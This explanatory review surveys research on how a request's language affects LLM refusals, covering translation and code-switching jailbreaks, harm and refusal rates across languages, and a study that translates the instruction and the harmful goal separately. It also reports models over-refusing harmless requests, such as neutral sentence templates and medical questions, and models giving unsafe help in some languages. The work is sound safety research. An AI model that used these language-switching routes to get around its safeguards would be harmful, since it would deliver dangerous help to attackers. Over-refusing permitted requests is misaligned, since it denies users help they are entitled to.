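# Does refusal depend on the language of the request or the language of the content?

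## In what places can language enter a request?

The large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept requests in dozens of languages. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. A model may refuse a harmful request in one language and comply with the same request in another. It is much less clear which words have to change language for that to happen, partly because a single request can contain several languages.

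Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, give a harmless example. An employee of a multinational company writes to an assistant in Spanish, pastes in an English email thread, and asks for a summary in Chinese to share with colleagues in China. The instruction, the words that tell the assistant what to do, is in Spanish. The supplied text, the material the user gives the model to work on, is in English. The response language is Chinese, so no single language describes the whole request.

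Many requests come without a document. In "write a script that renames my holiday photos", the instruction is "write a script", and the rest is the stated goal, which describes the thing to do or make. Harmful requests divide in the same way. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split requests such as "write a script that can exploit vulnerabilities" into what the user wants produced and the harmful content it concerns, and assign each part its own language.

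Language can also enter through recalled content, which is text or facts the model learned in training. For example, someone may ask in English for the words of a Korean folk song without typing any Korean. The five places where language can enter are therefore the instruction, stated goal, supplied text, recalled content and response.

### How models learn to refuse

A model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it to refuse requests reliably. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and developers score them and adjust the model towards those that scored well.

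*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the older approach as a binary choice in which the model either helped in full or said "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer therefore scores zero however useful it is, and a safe answer gets a higher reward if it offers general information or an alternative. Training also has to include harmless requests, since a model rewarded only for declining would presumably learn to decline everything. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on both benign and harmful queries for this purpose.

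The training recipe isn't specific to English, but most of the material is in English. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving model safety and found that 113 were exclusively in English. This is indirect evidence about training, because researchers built most of those datasets as tests and the big developers keep their training data private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, addresses training directly in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). It says that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and, where it does, covers only a handful of high-resource languages, those with plenty of text to train on.

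The reasons are mostly practical, and Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) list several in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Native speakers for such sensitive work are expensive and slow to recruit. Human red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, rarely cover low-resource languages at scale. Machine translation does not supply local context, such as the name of an extremist group that matters in one country. Language models that could produce the data cheaply often refuse to, since the data is harmful by design. So developers rely on refusal carrying over from English, but *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 European languages, concludes that it does not carry over reliably.

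### Refusal and the other outcomes

A refusal is a response that declines the task or replaces it with a warning or a safe alternative. If a user asks for a script to break into a hospital's database and the model instead offers advice on securing one, that is a refusal, even though the response is polite and informative. Unsafe compliance is a response that gives usable help towards the harmful goal, such as a working script.

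Zhou and colleagues give every response two separate yes-or-no labels, one for refusal and one for unsafe compliance. Neither rate can be worked out from the other, because a response can be neither or both. In one of their conditions the refusal rate was 84.7% and the unsafe-compliance rate 11.6%, so at least 3.7% of responses were neither. A response is both if, for instance, it opens with a refusal and then supplies the harmful detail. Refusal is easier to recognise than unsafe compliance, which requires a judgement about how much detail makes an answer "usable". On 185 responses that people had also labelled, the main automatic grader matched the human label 182 times for refusal and 178 times for unsafe compliance.

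Some of the responses that are neither refusals nor harmful help will be capability failures, harmless only because the model misunderstood the request or could not write a usable answer. For example, given the same hospital request in a language it handles poorly, a model might explain what a database is. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that models gave less relevant answers in low-resource languages because they followed instructions poorly there. The problem persists with better models and more widely used languages. Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to restate both parts of each of their 2,693 prompts, most of which mixed English with Chinese or Spanish, and it recovered both parts for only 70.4% of them. Refusals can therefore fall because models misunderstand requests, without any rise in dangerous help.

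False refusal, which many papers call over-refusal, is refusal of an acceptable request. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program because of the word "kill". Measuring false refusal across languages raises the same worry about ability, because a poor answer in Thai might come from safety training or just from poor Thai. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) therefore compare each model with a copy whose refusals they have disabled. Weak Thai should affect both versions, so a difference between them points to the safety training.

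It also matters who decides that a request is acceptable. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the dangerous words in harmful prompts to make harmless versions, then asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check the labels. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so measured rates of false refusal on prompts like these may well be too high.

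### Twenty-seven combinations

Zhan and colleagues write the languages of a request as a triplet of instruction language, content language and response language, so the email example is Spanish–English–Chinese. In their work, "content" always means supplied text. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the corresponding part is the stated goal, and in a request for song lyrics it would be recalled content. A result about one of these may not hold for the others.

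With three languages and three places, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and only three of them use a single language throughout. Testing each language alone therefore covers one combination in nine. For *n* languages the share is 1/*n*², so with ten languages, 990 of 1,000 combinations go untested. The bigger problem is that translating a whole request, such as from English–English–English to Spanish–Spanish–Spanish, changes three things at once. If the model behaves differently, nobody can tell which change was responsible. To find out, a researcher needs combinations that differ in only one place. With three languages, every single-language combination has six such neighbours.

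Zhan and colleagues built MTM-Bench, which tests all 27 combinations on harmless tasks. It has 90 short items of three kinds. In the first kind, the text means something other than it appears to, such as praise that is really criticism, and the model must identify the writer's actual view. In the second, a time or a room changes within a notice, and the model must give only the value that still holds. In the third, the model must describe an update, such as a workshop moving from Room 401 to Room 327, entirely in the response language. Each item appears in every combination, which gives 2,430 tests per model. The researchers tested 20 models, from LLaMA-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

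They score each answer on three points, each worth 0 or 1: whether the meaning is right (SC), whether the language is right (LC), and whether the answer obeys explicit constraints such as "one sentence only" (CC). Joint success is the product,

JS = SC × LC × CC,

so a perfect answer in the wrong language scores zero. Averaged over the models, the three parts came to 0.893, 0.905 and 0.880, and joint success to 0.745. The weakest model reached 0.537 and the strongest, Qwen3-Max, 0.840.

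The table shows the average joint success for each language in each place, averaged over the other two places. The range is the gap between the best and worst languages.

| Place | English | Spanish | Chinese | Range (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.018 (0.006 to 0.033) |
| Supplied text | 0.729 | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.029 (0.012 to 0.049) |
| Response | 0.819 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.113 (0.083 to 0.156) |

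The response language matters about four times as much as the language of the supplied text and about six times as much as that of the instruction. A regression that controls for the model and the item gives nearly the same result, with a drop of 0.108 when the response must be in Spanish instead of English and 0.113 when it must be in Chinese.

It is unclear how far this generalises, because the effect depends on how much language the model has to write. On the notices, where the answer is often just a number or a name, the response range is only 0.052, against 0.163 for the ironic texts and 0.180 for the updates. The scoring is also strict, since "Room 327" inside a Spanish answer counts as a failure. When Zhan and colleagues relaxed that rule on a subset of the updates, the Spanish score rose from 0.550 to 0.637, while the Chinese score barely moved, from 0.525 to 0.527, and English scored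 0.903 under both rules. Strictness therefore accounts for part of the Spanish penalty and almost none of the Chinese one. The test also has a real gap, because the team had no native or near-native Spanish speaker to check the Spanish items.

They also grouped the combinations by which place, if any, differs in language from the other two. Joint success is 0.829 when all three languages match, 0.795 when only the instruction differs, 0.746 when only the supplied text differs, 0.694 when only the response differs, and 0.705 when all three differ. The number of languages does not predict difficulty, since joint success is no lower when all three differ than when only the response differs. In the two best groups, the response shares the language of the supplied text, which may partly explain their higher scores because a model can then reuse phrases from the text without translating them.

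### When nobody names the response language

MTM-Bench specifies which language the model should answer in, but real users mostly don't. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 conversations mixing Korean and English from a public collection of chat logs. Users stated the language of the answer in only 45 of them, about 13%, so the model usually has to infer it from the rest of the conversation.

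They propose that the language of the response should depend on the task when the instruction and the supplied text are in different languages. Questions about the text, including requests to explain or summarise it, should be answered in the instruction's language. Work on the text itself, such as editing or continuing it, should stay in the text's language. For example, a Korean speaker who asks in Korean what an English passage means wants an answer in Korean, but if she asks in Korean for a better version of her English draft, she wants the new draft in English.

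Oh and colleagues checked the rule by asking native speakers of Korean and English which language they would expect for answers to instructions drawn from real chats. The researchers kept only the instructions on which annotators agreed, 57 in Korean and 54 in English. For more than 90% of these, at least two annotators said that an answer in the wrong language would lead them to specify the language next time or reject the answer. The researchers did not analyse the disagreements, so we don't know how often the rule is unclear. In pilot work on sentences that mix the two languages, small cues changed annotators' expectations, such as whether a word like "essay" was in English or Korean.

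The five models they tested answered in the expected language only 57.9% to 68.0% of the time when the instruction and the text were in different languages. The models almost always used the right language when told explicitly which one to use, so their difficulty is in choosing the language, not writing it. When they erred, they tended to answer in Korean where people expected English.

Neither study measures refusal. MTM-Bench would count an unwarranted refusal as a wrong answer, and OLA's pass rate records only the language of the response. The large effect of response language in MTM-Bench could come entirely from the difficulty of writing good Spanish or Chinese, which may be unrelated to whether a model agrees to help. The OLA results still complicate the design of refusal experiments, because if a researcher translates only the supplied text and leaves the response language open, the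 model may also answer in the new language.

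## What does translating a whole harmful request show?

The simplest way to test whether language affects refusal is to translate a harmful request in full, send both versions to a model and compare the answers. Two 2023 studies did this with the version of GPT-4 available then. Later papers still quote their figures, which are easy to misread.

### The 2023 results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent each version to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand as "bypass" if GPT-4 engaged with the request, "reject" if it refused, or "unclear" if the answer was nonsense or neither helped nor refused. In English, GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the instructions (five). The paper's headline figure for low-resource languages was 79%.

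The 79% figure describes an attacker who tries each instruction in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and succeeds if any of the four versions works. English got only one try. The individual rates were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani, an average of about 35%. If success in one language were unrelated to success in another, these rates would combine to 84%. The actual figure is close to that, so an instruction that failed in Zulu still had a good chance of working in one of the others. The combined figure is a fair measure of what someone with a translation tool could do. For a Zulu speaker who never switches language, the figure is 53%, which is still about 55 times the English rate.

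The Hmong results show that a low refusal rate doesn't always mean the model complied. GPT-4 refused under 5% of the Hmong instructions, fewer than in any other language, but two thirds of its answers were unclear. Often it only named the language or translated the instruction into English. In other cases it misread a word, for example by taking a "script" to be a play. Among clear answers, GPT-4 engaged with the request in 86% of the Hmong ones and 76% of the Zulu ones, although Zulu had the higher rate when all answers were counted. Yong and colleagues did not work out how much of the confusion came from Google's translations and how much from GPT-4's weak Hmong. They also set a fairly low bar for a bypass, counting any answer that engaged with the request even if its help was not usable.

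Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested accidental harm and deliberate attacks separately. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. In the accidental test, the researchers sent the plain translation, as an ordinary speaker of the language might. In the deliberate test, they added a jailbreak prompt, which is text designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

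| Test | Model | English | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | All nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 14.92% | 10.19% |
| Plain translation | GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 10.16% | 5.96% |
| With jailbreak prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72.06% | 81.90% | 79.37% | 80.92% |
| With jailbreak prompt | GPT-4 | 28.25% | 40.21% | 44.76% | 40.71% |

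Deng and colleagues report that harmful content is about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, that ratio depends heavily on Bengali, where they measured a rate of 28.25%. The rates in Swahili (7.94%) and Javanese (8.57%) were roughly the same as in Vietnamese (7.94%), which they class as high-resource. In the deliberate test, the jailbreak prompt raised ChatGPT's English rate from under 1% to 72%, and changing the language then added about nine points. That test was also an early experiment with mixed languages, because the jailbreak prompt stayed in English while the language of the harmful request changed.

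The two studies tested the same version of GPT-4 and got nearly the same success rates in several of the languages they shared, even though their prompts differed and only one team used human translators. The rates were 13.3% and 12.7% for Bengali, 3.7% and 3.5% for Arabic, and 2.7% and 3.5% for Chinese. Thai was less close, at 10.4% and 5.1%. The headline figures for low-resource languages are much further apart, at 79% and 10%. Much of that gap comes from the choice of languages and from the first study counting a request as a success if it worked in any of four languages. The studies also classify languages differently, with Bengali mid-resource in one and low-resource in the other.

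### Retesting with newer models

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) repeated the plain-translation test on seven later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. It tested Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and kept only the 47 prompts that machine translation preserved best. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model with a harm rate above 10%, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

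They contrast this with ChatGPT's 2023 rate of 83.49% in Swahili and conclude that safeguards have improved. I think the comparison is a mistake because the older figure comes from the test with the jailbreak prompt.

The plain Swahili translation scored 7.94%, so the like-for-like comparison shows no clear fall. The Zulu results are more encouraging. GPT-4 scored 53% in 2023, while every model here except DeepSeek scored under 10%, although the prompts were different. Language predicted which of three categories an answer fell into (harmful, harmless or unrelated to the question), but it did not significantly predict whether an answer was harmful or not (p = 0.089). With only 47 prompts, the test could easily have missed a real effect, and English had the lowest harm rate for every model.

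### Separating the language from the prompt

In a far larger study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that English is not always the safest language. They ran the 3,150 prompts from the 2023 collection ten times each through 61 configurations (16 models at various randomness settings), producing 1.9 million responses. They wanted to know whether a model fails in a language such as Swahili because all prompts are harder in that language or because particular prompts are.

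They borrowed a method from educational testing, where statisticians estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the model is the pupil, and a safe response is a correct answer. For prompt *i*, model *j* and language *L*,

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] ).

The first bracket is the model's safety, where θ is its general level and δ is how far that level shifts in this language. The second bracket is the prompt's difficulty, where β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is the general effect of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

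In an invented case with α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, the model responds safely in English 88% of the time. In another language with γ = 0.5, that rate drops to 82% for a typical prompt and to 50% for a prompt that also has τ = 1.5. A plain average over prompts would mix these last two cases.

The data alone cannot determine the split between γ and τ, because adding the same amount to every prompt's τ has the same effect as adding it to γ. The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for those. The results also depend on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with each of the other languages, the lists of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps had roughly 55 prompts in common. This is far more than expected by chance, but low enough to make any single list of problem prompts somewhat unreliable.

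Even after allowing for the language's general effect, 44% of the prompts outside the 40 were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share ranged from 17% to 27%. The largest gaps clustered in requests about theft, property crime and weapons, while requests about discrimination had smaller gaps. Including τ also improved predictions of held-out responses, from 0.888 to 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the prompt-specific gaps are too regular to be only noise.

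Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. They include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, whose harm rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding does not explain this difference, since a check found that Grok failed to understand only 2.2% of the time, and correcting for this changed the harm rates by less than one point. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but these included eight fewer from Grok and eight more from GPT. Zhang, Patel and colleagues consider the pattern specific to particular model families, but this shift suggests that it also depends on the prompts.

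They also found problems in the 2023 prompts. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found notable faults in 11% of them, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the most extreme cases. Some prompts were not harmful to begin with. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. An automatic grader rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. When a model wrongly refuses one of these prompts, the refusal is counted as safe.

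### When a model does not understand

Harm rates can also fall because a model does not understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers judged a sample of about 120 answers per model and language for harm and for signs that the model had understood. The table gives percentages for four of the models, in the order English / Yoruba / Pidgin.

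| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |

Qwen3-32B understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused almost none, so its harm rate in Yoruba, a thirteenth of the English rate, doesn't show that it is safer in Yoruba. Pidgin is a better test of how well its safety training carries over, because Qwen understood most of the Pidgin prompts. Its harm rate in Pidgin was more than double its rate in English.

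Equal harm rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English, refuses 90 and helps with 10. It receives the same 100 in another language, refuses 40, helps with 10 and misunderstands 50. The harm rate is 10% in both languages, but the model helped with 20% of the requests it understood in the second language. If a later version learned that language properly and nothing else changed, its overall harm rate there would probably rise towards 20%. Llama-3.3-70B had a harm rate of 31% in both Yoruba and Pidgin, but it refused none of the Yoruba prompts and 36% of the Pidgin ones.

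The natural correction is to count harm only among the requests that the model understood:

corrected harm rate = (harmful and understood) ÷ (understood).

Qwen showed understanding in 8% of its 120 Yoruba answers, or about ten, and 1%, or about one, were harmful. The corrected harm rate might therefore be around one in ten, close to the English 13%, but a single answer more or less would change it greatly. The measure of understanding also has a problem, because GPT-4o mini scored 50% in English and 72% in Yoruba, and it surely does not understand Yoruba better. It refused 47% of the English prompts, and annotators probably saw no sign of understanding in a bare refusal. A correction that drops refusals along with real confusion would exaggerate the harm rate most in the languages where a model refuses most.

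The Grok check suggests that stronger models need less correction. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists capability scores for Claude models of 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba and 94.0% to 99.2% in Swahili. Poor understanding is therefore a less plausible explanation for a low harm rate in those models than in Qwen3-32B.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Translation can also remove unwanted refusals. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 pairs of sentences in English and Swahili, built from neutral templates such as "A [person from some group] is known for...". GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English, about 3.4%, and none in Swahili. Of the 169, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none in either language.

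The researchers suggest that particular English words trigger the refusals, whatever the sentence means. The results are consistent with this, but the Swahili came from Google Translate, and native speakers found errors throughout, including in the names of some groups. Swahili users got fewer needless refusals but more stereotypes about race and ethnicity, which appeared in 51.2% of GPT-5.2's Swahili completions and 39.2% of its English ones. The extra refusals in English may explain part of that difference, since a refusal contains no stereotype. These results don't show how GPT-5.2 handles harmful requests in Swahili.

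*HealMed* (2026) found the opposite gap for ordinary medical questions. It put them to four models in nine languages, and GPT-4o refused 2.00% in Zulu and 1.50% in Swahili, but none in English. Those rates amount to eight and six refusals out of about 400 answers per language. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

A model can also have a low harm rate because it refuses too much. Neuwinger and colleagues found that attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B almost never succeeded, but it also refused harmless versions of the prompts at high rates in every language they tested.

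### How current models do

Recent models' refusal rates differ little between widely used languages. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in all nine combinations of English, Chinese and Spanish that Zhou and colleagues tried. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat app, 99.53% were. The false refusal rate was 0% without a system prompt and 0.34% with the app's prompt.

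These rates pool the seven languages, so they could hide a weak one. If each language had the same number of prompts, six languages at 96% and one at 87% would also give about 94.67%. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, an outside summary of Anthropic's card (*Section 8*) reports "minimal differences" between the same seven languages and a pooled rate of 97.84%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, so the September figures describe the previous version.

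None of the seven is a low-resource language of the kind that caused GPT-4 the most trouble in 2023, and recent evidence on those languages is thinner. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. However, there were only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were blunt while the others used stories, history or tradition. The scoring also searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance. The drop may be real, but this design can't show that language caused it. In the Yoruba study with native-speaker judges, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had a refusal rate of 69% in English and 55% in Yoruba, but its harm rate was lower in Yoruba.

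### Everything changes at once

Translating a whole request changes the language of the instruction, the stated goal and usually the response together, and better scoring and larger samples would not separate their effects. When Yong and colleagues sent GPT-4 a Zulu version of "write a script that can exploit vulnerabilities", all three changes could have mattered. GPT-4 might have failed to detect the danger in the Zulu words for "exploit vulnerabilities". Its training might have tied refusal to instructions in English. Or it might have detected the danger but been less likely to produce a refusal in Zulu because its training data contained few examples of one.

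The statistical model with γ and τ cannot show whether refusal depends on the language of the request or of the content, because both terms describe a whole translated prompt. A large τ for a Javanese request about weapons could come from translating the weapon's name or the verb that asks for instructions. Either would produce the same fall in refusals when the whole request is translated, so telling them apart requires keeping part of it in English.

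## Which part of a harmful request matters when only one part is translated?

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues translated only the instruction in one version of a harmful request and only the stated goal in another, then checked which version models refused more often. Three of the four models refused less often when the goal was in Spanish than when the instruction was. In Chinese, only one model showed a clear difference between the two versions.

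### Earlier experiments with mixed languages

Many bilingual people switch languages within a conversation or even a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) based a safety test (CSRT) on this habit. For each of the 315 prompts that Deng and colleagues collected in 2023, they gave GPT-4o ten translations and asked it to combine them into one prompt. The combined prompts contained 7.8 languages on average.

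Harmful answers from GPT-4o rose from 13.7% in English to 26.0% with the mixed prompts. Its refusals fell much further, from 99.2% to 54.2%, and the share of answers that showed it had understood the prompt fell from 89.1% to 67.2%. Confusion therefore probably explains many of the lost refusals. The paper's headline claim, repeated in later papers, is that CSRT produces 46.7% more successful attacks than English prompts. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's main table, where the harm rate rises by at least 90% for each of the six models shown. It does match the raw harm rate of one model, 46.74% for Qwen 1.5 (7B).

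*Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) translated each word of 120 harmful questions into a language chosen at random from a small set, and told the model to answer in the same mixture. With one mixture of four languages, 40.3% of GPT-4o's answers were unsafe, compared with none in plain English. A tool designed to detect abusive language scored the answers, so the scores may not reflect how much usable help the answers gave.

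They also varied the language of the question and the answer separately, using three language mixtures. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers when the question was in English and only the answer had to be mixed. The unsafe rate was 10% to 16% with a mixed question and an English answer, and 27% to 31% when both were mixed. Asking for a mixed answer therefore had no effect when the question was in English, but doubled or tripled the unsafe rate when the question was mixed.

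Neither study can show which part of the request matters. Both mix languages throughout the question, so the instruction and the goal change language together, and the pattern of mixing differs from prompt to prompt.

An earlier study by the October team came closer. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, kept the grammar of 370 harmful requests in English and translated some of the noun phrases into Chinese. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 71.4% to 63.2%, but it also lowered the rate of unsafe compliance from 14.9% to 6.5%. However, the researchers chose phrases by grammar rather than meaning, so they might have translated "a script" in one request and the target of an attack in another. Each request also had only one mixed version, and comparing the parts would have required a second version with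 the languages swapped.

### How the October study divides a request

When the October study translates the instruction or the stated goal, the words that join them stay in English. The table shows this with an invented, harmless request.

| What is in Spanish | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Write a poem that can cheer up a tired nurse |
| Instruction only | Escribe un poema that can cheer up a tired nurse |
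| Goal only | Write a poem that can animar a una enfermera cansada |
| Both | Escribe un poema that can animar a una enfermera cansada |

The words "that can" belong to the matrix language. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao et al., 2026) defines this as the language that supplies a mixed sentence's grammatical frame, such as its word order, while an embedded language contributes words. The matrix language here is always English, because if it followed the language of the instruction, translating the instruction would also change the grammar of the whole sentence.

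The instruction and the goal can each be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine versions of each request. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 harmful requests from two public test sets. Three language models marked where the instruction and the goal began and ended, and the researchers kept the 245 requests for which at least two models agreed on both parts. Google's translation system translated each part separately, and a program put the translations back into the English sentence. The researchers did not use a language model to rewrite the prompts because it might have softened the harmful ones or refused to handle them.

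Some requests end with a qualifier, such as "in under twenty lines". In the pilot, the researchers put qualifiers in the same language as the goal, so translating the goal changed two pieces of text, while translating the instruction changed only one. For requests with this imbalance, Gemini gave unsafe help 13.2 points more often when the goal was translated than when the instruction was. For the other requests, the gap was zero. The imbalance may not have caused the whole gap, because the two groups contained different requests and the result depended on how the researchers combined repeated answers. It was still a good reason to keep qualifiers in English after the pilot, so that each side of the comparison had exactly one translated piece of text.

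An automatic check then removed prompts that had lost their original meaning, could not be read as a sentence, or received no verdict on meaning from the checking model. A request stayed in the study only if all nine versions passed, which left 190 requests. Each model answered every version once, with randomness set to zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 graded the answers, and Qwen3.8-Flash graded them again to check the first labels.

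### The swap contrast

The main measure compares two versions of the same request that each have one part in the same foreign language:

swap contrast = refusal rate with only the instruction translated − refusal rate with only the goal translated.

A positive contrast means that the model refuses less often when the goal is translated than when the instruction is. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable responses to both Spanish versions of 188 requests. It refused 12 of them only when the instruction was in Spanish and 2 only when the goal was. The contrast is (12 − 2) ÷ 188, or +5.3 percentage points.

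| Model | Refusal in English | Spanish swap (95% interval) | Chinese swap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |

The figure 5.3 appears three times because each contrast is a net difference of ten requests out of about 190. Mistral's Spanish result is much stronger, with 28 requests in one direction and 2 in the other. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly everything in every version, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

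A contrast near zero can mean that neither part matters or that both matter about equally. The refusal rates for each version distinguish these cases. The next table gives these rates as percentages from the second grader, which agreed with the first on about 98% of the refusal labels for Gemini and DeepSeek. Each cell lists instruction only / goal only / both.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese |
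|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.3 | 95.3 / 89.4 / 88.4 | 93.2 / 88.2 / 87.3 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4 | 94.7 / 89.5 / 90.0 | 95.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.9 | 88.4 / 76.3 / 77.9 | 81.6 / 79.5 / 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 99.5 / 99.5 / 99.5 | 98.9 / 98.9 / 98.4 |

In Chinese, DeepSeek and Mistral both have small swap contrasts, but DeepSeek's refusals barely changed after either translation, while Mistral's fell noticeably after each. In Spanish, for all three models whose refusals fell, translating the goal alone lowered refusal about as much as translating both parts. A test that translated only the whole request would have found a similar drop but not shown that most of it came from the goal.

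Zhou and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each part. For the goal, they compared English and translated versions while holding the instruction's language fixed, then averaged the results over instructions in English, Chinese and Spanish. Translating the goal lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 6.7 points in Spanish and 8.3 in Chinese, and DeepSeek's by 6.3 points in Spanish and 1.4 in Chinese. Translating the instruction lowered refusal rates by only 1.1 to 2.3 points across both models and both languages, too small a change to distinguish from zero. The instruction may matter more for Mistral, whose refusal rate fell by 4.0 points when it was translated into Chinese, though that result narrowly missed significance after correction.

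In this study, fewer refusals went with more harmful help. Gemini gave usable help in 3.7% of its answers when the instruction was in Spanish and the goal in English, and in 9.6% when the languages were reversed. Mistral's rates were 11.6% and 22.6%, and DeepSeek's were 5.3% and 10.0%. With Chinese in place of Spanish, DeepSeek's rate was 3.7% either way.

When the goal stayed in English, giving the instruction in Spanish lowered refusal by one point or less in Gemini and Mistral. Refusal should have fallen sharply if the main problem were that training had tied it to English instructions, which was one explanation for GPT-4's failures in Zulu. The results fit better with refusal being weaker when the harm itself is described in Spanish. They don't show whether the models failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway, which would require evidence from inside the model.

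### Which differences survive correction?

Researchers who run many tests should expect some to look significant by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. Zhou and colleagues planned six tests, three each for Gemini and DeepSeek, covering the Spanish swap, the Chinese swap and the difference between the two. If no effect were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

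They used the Holm correction to control this risk. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. DeepSeek's difference between Spanish and Chinese remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.002. The next smallest p-values were 0.013 each, for the Spanish swaps in Gemini and DeepSeek. Multiplied by five, they came to 0.065, so neither swap was significant after correction, and nor was Gemini's Chinese swap.

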